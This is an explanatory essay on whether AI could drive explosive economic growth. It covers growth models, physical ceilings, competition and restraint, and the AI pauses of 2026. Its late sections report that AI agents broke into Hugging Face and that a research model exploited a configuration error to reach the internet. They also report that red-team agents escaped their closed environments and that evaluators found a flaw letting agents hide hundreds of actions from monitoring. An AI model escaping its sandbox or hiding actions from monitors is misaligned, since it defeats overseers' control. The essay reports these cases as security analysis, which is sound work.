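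The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, objected that the pattern depends on which events people choose. He also argued that an S-curve fits such milestones at least as well, which would mean change is fastest around now and will soon slow.

An older list shows how sensitive the method is to the choice of dates. In 1947, François Meyer identified four upswings in human development, which Roodman dates to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each around 0.4 times as long as the last. If the gaps kept shrinking at that average rate, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2190. Replacing 1100 with 1450, for the printing press, changes the gaps to 3,950, 2,000 and 300 years and moves the limit to about 1860.

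Combining many lists reduces the effect of individual taste but not of shared habits. People know and remember more events from recent centuries, so the gaps between events on almost any list shrink towards the present. A scholar in ancient Rome with the same habit would have found a singularity approaching in Roman times. Data on population and output have their own problems, but researchers at least measure the same quantity throughout.

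### What remains of the historical argument

Even if the early figures are badly wrong, growth is far faster now than it was under farming, and it was faster under farming than under hunting. Growth has been steady at a few percent a year for only about two of the last hundred centuries. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the earlier trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution, so the recent trend alone is weak evidence that growth will stay near its present rate for another century.

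The estimated chance of another acceleration depends heavily on how one interprets the past. If growth has accelerated in two steps over ten thousand years, the chance is about 2% per century, or higher if the interval between steps is shrinking. Roodman's hyperbolic model implies that an explosion this century is almost certain, although growth since 2000 has already fallen well below its predictions. The historical data are too poor to support a specific figure between these extremes. They give some reason to take a new growth mode seriously, but little evidence about when it would begin or whether AI would cause it.

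## Automated production and explosive economic growth

Falling birth rates have broken the feedback loop between population and output, but machines that do people's work could restore it. They would need to be able to replace people in nearly every job, including building machines, but they wouldn't need to be smarter than people.

### Workers that can be built

Companies already reinvest output in machinery, but they can't use it to produce more workers. If workers earn about 70% of all income, doubling the machinery while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 23%. The next doubling takes twice as much investment and raises output by the same 23%. Wear also grows with the amount of machinery, so eventually everything people save goes into replacing old machinery, and growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce grows.

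Suppose instead that machines do all the work and that doubling the number of machines doubles output. Each machine produces goods worth as much as itself every year, 30% of output goes into new machines, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. An economy with 1,000 machines then produces goods worth 1,000 machines, adds 300 and loses 100, so it starts the second year with 1,200 and the third with 1,440. Output grows 20% a year and doubles every 3.8 years, compared with the 19 years it took to double from 2000.

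The growth rate is the share of output saved times the machines' yearly yield, minus wear. None of these depends on how many machines there are, so growth is exponential, at a fast but constant rate. That rate is sensitive to the yield. If machines took two years to earn back their cost, the economy would grow by only 5% a year, and if they took three, it wouldn't grow at all.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply returns to research effort (r) of about 0.32, so each doubling of research raises productivity by about 25%. If machines also do the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to the number of machines, the growth rate rises.

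| Number of machines | Yearly yield with automated research, as a multiple of cost | Growth without research | Growth with automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1.25 | 20% | 27% |
| 4,000 | 1.56 | 20% | 37% |
| 8,000 | 1.95 | 20% | 48% |
| 32,000 | 3.03 | 20% | 81% |
| 1,024,000 | 9.19 | 20% | 266% |

If research paid off without delay, the number of machines would become infinite after just under 13 years. Any minimum time for building a factory would keep the number finite, as generation times do in AI research, but growth would still be very fast.

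An r of 0.32 would be far too low for a software intelligence explosion, which needs an r above 1, but it is enough here because research doesn't have to sustain the feedback loop alone. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the general condition that growth accelerates when r + d is above 1, where d is the returns to scale in production. Doubling every input that can be built multiplies output by 2^d, and better technology multiplies it by a further 2^r. With r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68, and the machine economy above has a d of 1.

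Automating production matters more for explosive growth than automating research. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of economic growth models that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Three ways to reach 30% a year

Explosive economic growth usually means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, the threshold used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but also require output to exceed its previous peak, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They think three things could drive growth past this threshold, one of which is the combination of reproducible labour and better ideas in the table above.

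Growth could also become explosive just from adding more AI workers, even if technology doesn't improve. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. If the brain does about 10^15 calculations per second, as they assume, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. People would then need to save 20% of output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

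This result is sensitive to the assumed cost of an AI worker. If matching the brain takes 10^16 calculations per second, which is within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling chip prices would offset the higher cost in a little over eight years, at the halving time of 2.5 years that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. The cost of a body would be harder to offset. Their figure covers only computing and electricity, though they mention that industrial robots cost about $100,000 each. Adding one robot per AI worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%.

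Many jobs can be automated without robots, and mass production would make robots cheaper. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd cites a calculation by Epoch AI in which output grows 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. He adds that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could perhaps produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. So the price of robots is at least as important to this argument as the price of computing.

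The remaining driver is a one-off jump in output. Under the ceiling formula in the discussion of bottlenecks, automating 90% of tasks can raise output up to a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. That would average 30% growth a year over 17.5 years, but less than 10% a year over 50. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force.

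Even gradual automation could bring a late burst of growth, because the last tasks left to automate hold back everything else. In the extreme case, tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), AI takes over one percentage point of them each year, and people move to the remaining tasks. Output then only doubles in the first 50 years, growing 1.4% a year. It also doubles in the five years it takes to go from 90% to 95% automation, then grows fivefold in the four years from 95% to 99%, or about 50% a year. This is a good argument against expecting slow automation to mean slow growth throughout, but it assumes that the last tasks are automated on schedule, and they are probably last because they are hard.

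### Objections, and how many numbers the replies contain

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find none decisive. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI comes to do nearly all work, and they think any probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

Governments could forbid or delay much of the automation. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rewards for allowing it would be enormous and that a ban would have to cover the whole world for decades. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial lead from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. England, however, was trying to keep machines from foreigners while using them at home, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that won't let AI practise medicine or sit as a judge. Such rules could leave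 humans doing the kind of tasks that hold back output.

They also point out that limits on large training runs weaken as software improves. They estimate that efficiency in computer vision doubles every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a fixed computing limit would allow the equivalent of 180 to 10,000 times as much training after ten years. This estimate concerns building AI, and they give none for how long rules on its use might last. The length of the delay matters a great deal because if regulation stretched the hundredfold rise over 40 years, growth would average about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

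Land, energy and capital could run short even if labour didn't. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. They put human energy use at about 0.09% of incoming sunlight in one passage and 0.01% in another, but even the larger figure leaves room for a thousandfold increase. They say that such limits would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. That is slightly too generous, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year.

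The condition r + d > 1 is a better test of whether a fixed input prevents growth from accelerating. If land and other inputs in fixed supply account for 10% of production, d is about 0.9 and growth still accelerates. Their share would have to reach 32% to stop the acceleration. But it could rise, because an irreplaceable input takes up more of total spending as it becomes scarce.

Whether factories and power stations could multiply at 30% a year is less certain. Proponents argue that China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years, so the world would need only twice China's best rate, with AI to help. But China was copying technology from elsewhere, and it could import machines and raw materials, which the world as a whole can't do.

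Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk of bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one bottleneck, human population, appeared along the way. From that single case, they use a simple statistical rule to estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower this to "unlikely", mainly because returns in production seem to be well above 0.68, but don't give a new probability.

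People might also prefer some services from other people. Audiences still pay to watch humans play chess, even though programs beat every grandmaster. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people would prefer humans for 5–10% of today's tasks and that σ is about 0.7, and calculate that output would rise between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. They offer no survey or spending data for the 5–10%. With 25% of tasks and a σ of one third, which they consider pessimistic, output would still rise eightfold, but this would have to happen within about eight years to count as explosive. The eightfold figure also assumes that everyone who loses a job moves into these services. If nobody did, output would only double.

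The overall judgement of even odds is therefore less rigorous than the equations around it. Erdil and Besiroglu rate four of the serious objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth: regulation, slow inputs, slow automation, and AI too unreliable to deploy. If each independently had a 15% chance of blocking it, the chance that none did would be 52%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 81%. They argue that the objections overlap because most need a low σ, which makes it more likely that all of them fail together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes both their paper and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. That seems fair, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that they are applying growth models to conditions far outside those in which the models have been tested.

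### Linking the research sectors

Davidson and colleagues model linked research sectors with two feedback loops. A technological loop runs between fields of research, and an economic loop lets higher output pay for more research and chips. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

As a simplified illustration of this condition, suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. A 10% rise in the supply of AI labour then raises combined human and AI effort by about 1.3%.

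- In chip research, where r is about 5, 1.3% more effort eventually makes chips 6.5% better.
- In software research, taking r as 1, it makes software 1.3% better.
- In the rest of the economy, more labour and better technology (with an r of 0.32) raise output by about 2%, once companies have also invested in more ordinary machinery. This assumes that labour earns 60% of income. Spending on chips then rises by 2% too.

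Better chips, better software and more spending together increase the supply of AI labour by 9.8%, almost as much as the 10% increase that started the round. If AI did slightly more of the work, each round would produce a larger increase than the one that started it, and growth would become self-sustaining.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find the same 13% threshold with the full model when automation is equal in all sectors. Chip research matters most because its returns have been so high. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production (five times in the simplified version). Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, but automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

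The simplified calculation also helps explain their six-year simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. A 10% rise in AI labour now improves software by 10%, and the other sectors add about 3.3%. With those additions, the loop would sustain itself even if r for software were only about 0.67. The chess estimate of 0.83 would therefore be high enough, though it is too low for software to explode alone. Small amounts of automation elsewhere can make up for a weak software loop, which is the model's most useful contribution to the dispute about r.

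The six-year date depends on stronger assumptions than the possibility of an explosion does. The calculation assumes that AI does all software research from the start, whereas companies today report that AI leads at most about a quarter of theirs. It also sets σ to 1, so the tasks left to people slow growth but never cap it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks. They find that fast enough automation can offset bottlenecks, but they do not give a date for that result. They also note that close to the threshold, an explosion in output could take many decades.

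Like simpler models, the model is also weakened by the limits on parallel research that Epoch AI describes and the minimum generation time that Ord expects. Here the time needed to build chip factories would end the hyperbolic phase. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the explosion condition with economic loops as future work, so the 13% figure is best read as a sign that the threshold could be low.

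### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs that an economy should show before it reaches a singularity. He defines the economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth rise sharply. He thinks it depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Robin Hanson about an early version of the study, describes a typical simulation. The workforce stays the same size, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because capital slowly replaces labour and people can build unlimited capital.

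Capital's share of income rises slowly when σ is so close to 1. If the effective amount of capital per worker grows by 10% a year, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by only about 1.9% a year, so it takes 36 years to double. With σ at 2, it would double in less than 15 years.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. The model predicts that productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing down. It also predicts that the share of income going to owners of capital should be heading towards 100%. By Hanson's count, the data contradicted four of the six predictions. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Nordhaus's conclusion that the break will not come before 2100.

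The tests are good evidence that computers up to the 2010s were not gradually moving the economy towards a singularity. They are weaker evidence about machines that can do a person's whole job, because such machines would raise σ, which the model holds fixed. The tests would also give little warning unless growth accelerated gradually, and in the example with σ at 0, growth would look ordinary for the first 50 years. The capital share may be more informative, since it should start to move as soon as companies replace people with machines on a large scale. Todd, who expects explosive growth if AI becomes a true substitute for workers, concedes that financial market prices don't point to any acceleration either.

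### When the remaining tasks take over

Charles Jones expects the tasks people still do to limit national output as well as research. Jones and Tonetti analyse the mechanism in detail, and Davidson and colleagues describe it as endogenous dampening, meaning that each additional AI worker contributes less than the one before. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, people keep doing the other half, and σ is 0.5.

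| AI's output on its tasks | National output | Effect of doubling AI's output again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | +4.8% |
| 100 | 1.98 | +0.5% |
| Unlimited | 2 | none |

The first few doublings help a lot, but after that, further investment in machines yields almost nothing. If people moved to the remaining tasks, the limit would be 4 instead of 2, but the pattern would be the same. For growth to continue, AI must keep automating more tasks.

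Past automation seems to support Jones. Machines have taken over most of the farm and factory tasks that people did two centuries ago, yet US income per person has grown at a steady 1.7% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that earlier machines never made labour reproducible, because people remained essential and could not be manufactured. Similarly, in the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' condition, automating production alone accelerates growth only when it is complete, so a century of partial factory automation would not have accelerated growth. Neither reply shows that AI will automate the last tasks, which Jones doubts.

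Forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree on this point. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, while the investment firm ARK Invest considers growth of 7% plausible. Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% under certain conditions. Its *GATE* model starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Todd reports that with the default settings, output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15, with 500 billion AI workers. The forecasts cover different periods and assume different AI abilities, so they contradict one another less than they seem to.

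Another worry is that people without jobs couldn't buy what the machines produce. Todd replies that wages would rise at first in the jobs AI can't do. He adds that more than half of Americans have over $100,000 in assets, which a boom would multiply, and that taxes already redistribute a large part of national income. The asset argument depends on what people own, since a family home might not gain much value from cheap robots. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. If output rose tenfold while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same. But companies are also buyers. In an economy that invests 30% of its output in machines, companies buy that 30% themselves, and they could raise the share if returns were high.

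### Why output could lag behind capability

Output statistics weight each product by its price, so a product counts for less as it becomes abundant and cheap. Suppose software accounts for 5% of all spending, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, and AI makes software free in unlimited quantities. National output would rise by about 5% in total, or 11% if the programmers all found equally productive work elsewhere. Spread over ten years, that adds at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even if the quantity of software grows a millionfold.

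The modest rise in output accurately reflects how much better off people are, because people with unlimited software still want housing, food and medical care. An intelligence explosion confined to AI research could also raise output only modestly. The best systems might become many times more capable while companies and consumers were still learning to use the previous ones, and only their use of the new abilities would add to output.

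Statisticians could also miss some of the growth, because they can be slow to include new kinds of product and their figures barely count free services such as Wikipedia. Erdil and Besiroglu think these errors are too small to hide explosive growth. One study they cite found that counting free content would have raised annual US growth by about 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. In the United States and other large economies, later, more complete data have usually confirmed the first estimates of output.

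They also note that chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if a taste for human services, such as live concerts, held back measured output. If automated factories doubled the number of chips every few months, measured output might grow only a little faster than before, because chip prices would collapse as supply rose.

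## Physical limits and deliberate restraint

Even the most explosive of these economies would eventually stop accelerating, because machines need energy and materials, and nobody can make software infinitely efficient. A real acceleration ends when it reaches a limit or when people stop it. How much it changes before then depends mostly on how far away the limit is.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

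Ord gives a simple equation for growth that starts out exponential and then levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is negligible. As A approaches K, the second term catches up with the first and growth stops. The result is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. In the table, A starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
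|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 512,000 | 999 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 999,000 | 1,000 |

After five years, the curves differ by only 3%, yet one has about five doublings left and another has fifteen. On a logistic curve, the percentage shortfall from pure exponential growth is roughly the percentage of the ceiling already reached. Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10% therefore can't detect the ceiling until A reaches about a tenth of it, when just over three doublings remain. A visible slowdown isn't conclusive either, since a new technology may take over as the old one flattens out.

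If growth is hyperbolic, the ceiling has almost no effect on when the explosion happens. Suppose dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling, time is in years and A starts at 1. Without the ceiling, A would become infinite after one year. A reaches half the ceiling after a year and two days if the ceiling is 1,000, and after a year and six minutes if it is a million, though the second explosion is a thousand times larger. Ord expects a hyperbola to stop fitting real growth sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

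### How far away the ceiling might be

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far software could go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated many possible software intelligence explosions, varying three numbers:

- how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research (2 to 32 times)
- the returns to research effort, r (0.4 to 3.6)
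- how much more efficient software can still become at that point (between 10^6 and 10^16 times)

They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined yearly gains from better software and more chips at their recent pace.

The ceiling limits these results. Suppose effective compute has been rising tenfold a year. If software can improve by at most a factor of 10^6, there is room for only six years' worth of such progress, however fast the research goes, while a limit of 10^16 leaves room for sixteen years' worth.

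This range is also the most speculative of the three. It came from asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond the level of the human brain. In a comment on the study, one of its authors accepted that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. The range should presumably extend downwards too, which would make explosions that soon run out more likely.

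In the earlier calculation using Chan and colleagues' figures, efficiency has to rise 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast, and every ceiling in the range allows that. With the *GATE* defaults, efficiency has to rise three-trillion-fold for the same speedup. If every power of ten in the range is equally likely, there is about a two-in-three chance that the ceiling is too low for that.

Physics sets a firmer limit on the energy efficiency of chips. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. A leading AI chip of 2022 did about 10^15 calculations a second on 700 watts. If each calculation erases about 1,000 bits, a chip operating at Landauer's limit could do about 240,000 times as many calculations with the same energy, which is about 18 more doublings in efficiency. Chips that avoid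 erasing information could in principle do better, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary designs.

The energy supply leaves more room for growth. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, human energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched incoming sunlight, and AI probably accounts for less than 1% of today's use. Better chips and more energy together might allow ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing. With 6 to 16 more from software, effective compute could grow by 16 to 26 orders of magnitude.

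An abstract of *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives a range of 20 to 30. As worded, the range applies to each feedback loop separately, but it looks more plausible as a total for software, chip technology and chip production combined. All these figures are rough, but they suggest that physics alone is unlikely to stop an explosion early, though diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments still could.

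Progress could also stall well below the physical limits if developers reached a design that no small change improved. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because a system can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably still improve it. Designers can also jump to a different design that looks promising, which he calls "hill-leaping".

### Problems that more intelligence barely helps with

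Some tasks have their own ceilings. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the game can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

Physical limits also apply to forecasting chaotic systems, such as the weather, because a tiny error in measuring the present state grows exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere but couldn't recover details that nobody had measured. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that no improvement in measurement would extend weather forecasts beyond a few weeks, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

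This limits what an intelligence explosion could achieve more than whether one could happen, since building a better AI researcher doesn't require predicting the weather. Chalmers would call it a correlation obstacle, meaning that the self-improving ability can grow without improving some other ability that people care about. Intelligent agents can often work around the problem. Engineers can't predict the gusts that will hit a bridge next year, but they can build it to withstand them.

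Slow processes outside the computer may matter more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that is generally more capable than people might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

### Whether competition rules out a halt

Even if the physical ceiling is that distant, people might still choose to stop well below it, though Vinge thought that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought competition would also favour machines without strict safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less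 capable.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are what he calls motivational defeaters, in which people or machines could continue toward one but choose not to. A war or an energy shortage would be a situational defeater. People might lose the will to build more intelligent systems as a singularity approached, or use laws, money or force to prevent others from building them. He doubts that prevention could work indefinitely.

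AI systems might themselves decline to build successors, either because people designed them to or because they judged that successors would harm their interests. A single system that greatly valued building more intelligent ones could still do so, but probably only if it came first, because other AI systems might otherwise be able to control it.

When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the US Army's academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent such systems, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

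Vinge's argument against restraint assumes that being first is worth having. If the winner would also lose control of its machines, every competitor would be better off stopping, though each would need a way to check that the others had stopped too. But nobody knows in advance which step is the dangerous one, and each step before it brings an advantage. The argument is therefore stronger against stopping early than against stopping at a danger that everyone recognises.

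### The pauses and appeals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about research automated by AI. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

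OpenAI then slowed down on its own, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Some research continued throughout. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

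Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a more general slowdown in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the plan's three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination that includes China. Anthropic committed itself to the first stage.

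*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported on the day the essay appeared that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis also supported it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Alberto, the governments were less receptive. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

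Others wanted restraint but didn't trust the companies to provide it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that no AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to attack its defences during the pause. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their closed environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training.

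In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

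These pauses count against the strongest version of Vinge's claim. OpenAI accepted real setbacks in the middle of a race, though no law required it to. It has also committed to slowing or stopping work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard. But the pauses were short and were meant to make it safe enough to continue. Even if all of OpenAI's frontier research had stopped for both the two weeks and the 11 days, it would have lost about 7% of a year. METR still judged in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though most of METR's evidence came from before the pauses could have had much effect.

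The decision Chalmers had in mind, not to proceed at all, has so far only been proposed. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Calls for such measures grew in November, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang hadn't offered to slow Meta's own work. He wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated an agreement with China.

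### What a delay could change

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that slowing AI progress would achieve little. If AI reaches a threshold where an intelligence explosion begins, halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt. Smith thinks frightened governments could arrange a slowdown but, like Vinge, not a halt. He doesn't expect the extra years to make the explosion safe, because research on controlling AI would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

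A delay alone doesn't remove a fixed threshold, as Smith says, but the extra years could change what people build before they reach it. Chan and colleagues worry that a fast explosion would leave little time to adapt, or to coordinate on slowing or giving up particular capabilities. Extra time helps some defences more than the threats they counter. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one person at a time. Five more years of building vaccine factories would be useful even if the threshold stayed where it was.

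A delay could also affect whether people cross the threshold at all. An international halt would require ways to verify that nobody was cheating, which would take years to develop. Smith is confident that a halt is impossible, which may be true in 2028 but not in 2037. Vinge accepted that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear.

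Smith also considers only a slowdown before the explosion, but people could impose limits during it. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes monthly caps on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. In the earlier example with a one-month floor on generation times, A grew about 131,000-fold by month 36. If a rule raised the floor to six months, only five generations would finish by then, and A would grow 32-fold. Developers would try to fit more improvement into each generation, so the rule would also have to limit how much each generation could improve. It would have to bind every company and country capable of running such a loop, and the 1,171 employees described the tools for enforcing it as missing.

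## Whether steady progress alone amounts to a break

If AI can cause a break at its present pace, a cap on acceleration would not prevent it. Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion in November 2026 that AI is on course for such a break. He wrote that at the current steady rate it will surpass people in most fields within "a fairly small number of years", and that even robotics looks within reach. He is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay against one, he wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not one happens.

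### The leap in mathematics

Smith's best example is mathematics. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel says the model took 88 hours. Smith points out that nobody counts these three years as an intelligence explosion and asks how a real one would look any different.

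Part of the leap may come from the fact that a single error can ruin a proof. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps. A system that gets 98% of steps right completes about 2% of such proofs. At 99.5% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 82%. Smooth gains in accuracy per step can therefore produce a sharp rise in the share of proofs completed.

Mathematics also suits training on automatically checked answers. Patel thinks AI research does too, and he expects a similar leap there, followed by an explosion. Smith takes the leap in mathematics as a sign that no explosion is necessary. On either reading, that leap is weak evidence about fields where practice is slow and answers are hard to check. Smith observed in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI had started to take on mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work. Employment in long-distance trucking was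 slightly higher than ten years earlier, and he didn't expect mathematicians to lose their jobs in large numbers either.

### Ten years at today's pace

If AI improved for ten years at today's rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score would rise by 140 points, about eight times the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, so a system that can do an eight-hour task today could, at the same pace, do a single task of more than a year's work three years from now. After ten years, the horizon would be about a million years of work, which nobody could test. Steady progress on these scales could therefore mean an enormous change in what machines can do, although neither scale measures whether a system can learn a job while doing it.

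Someone forecasting test scores, or a company deciding how many chips to order, would find that earlier trends held for the whole ten years. A student who chose a career in 2026 based on the past twenty years of wages might do very badly, and so might a government that got most of its tax revenue from those wages. People whose jobs require a licence or manual work might notice little until late in the decade. National output could also stay near its old trend for some time if it were limited by the tasks people still had to do.

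### How smooth progress causes sudden change

Smith attributes such changes to people adopting a technology once it becomes worth the money. Improvements before that point have little effect. Afterwards, productivity rises quickly wherever the technology is useful, then levels off. He calls the result "a whole bunch of little local Singularities".

In the example below, an AI system costs $5 per task and its error rate halves every year. A worker costs $50 per task and makes mistakes in 2% of tasks, or 0.1% when a mistake would be very expensive. The figures are the average cost per task, including the cost of mistakes.

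| | A mistake costs $100 | A mistake costs $1,000 | A mistake costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $52 | $70 | $150 |
| AI now (40% errors) | $45 | $405 | $40,005 |
| AI after 2 years (10%) | $15 | $105 | $10,005 |
| AI after 3 years (5%) | $10 | $55 | $5,005 |
| AI after 8 years (0.16%) | $5 | $7 | $161 |
| AI after 9 years (0.08%) | $5 | $6 | $83 |

Companies would start to replace workers in the second column in the third year and in the third column in the ninth, although nothing unusual happens to the AI in either year. Because different tasks reach this point at different dates, total use of AI could still rise smoothly. Use would jump if many tasks reached it together, for instance because one new ability removed an obstacle they shared.

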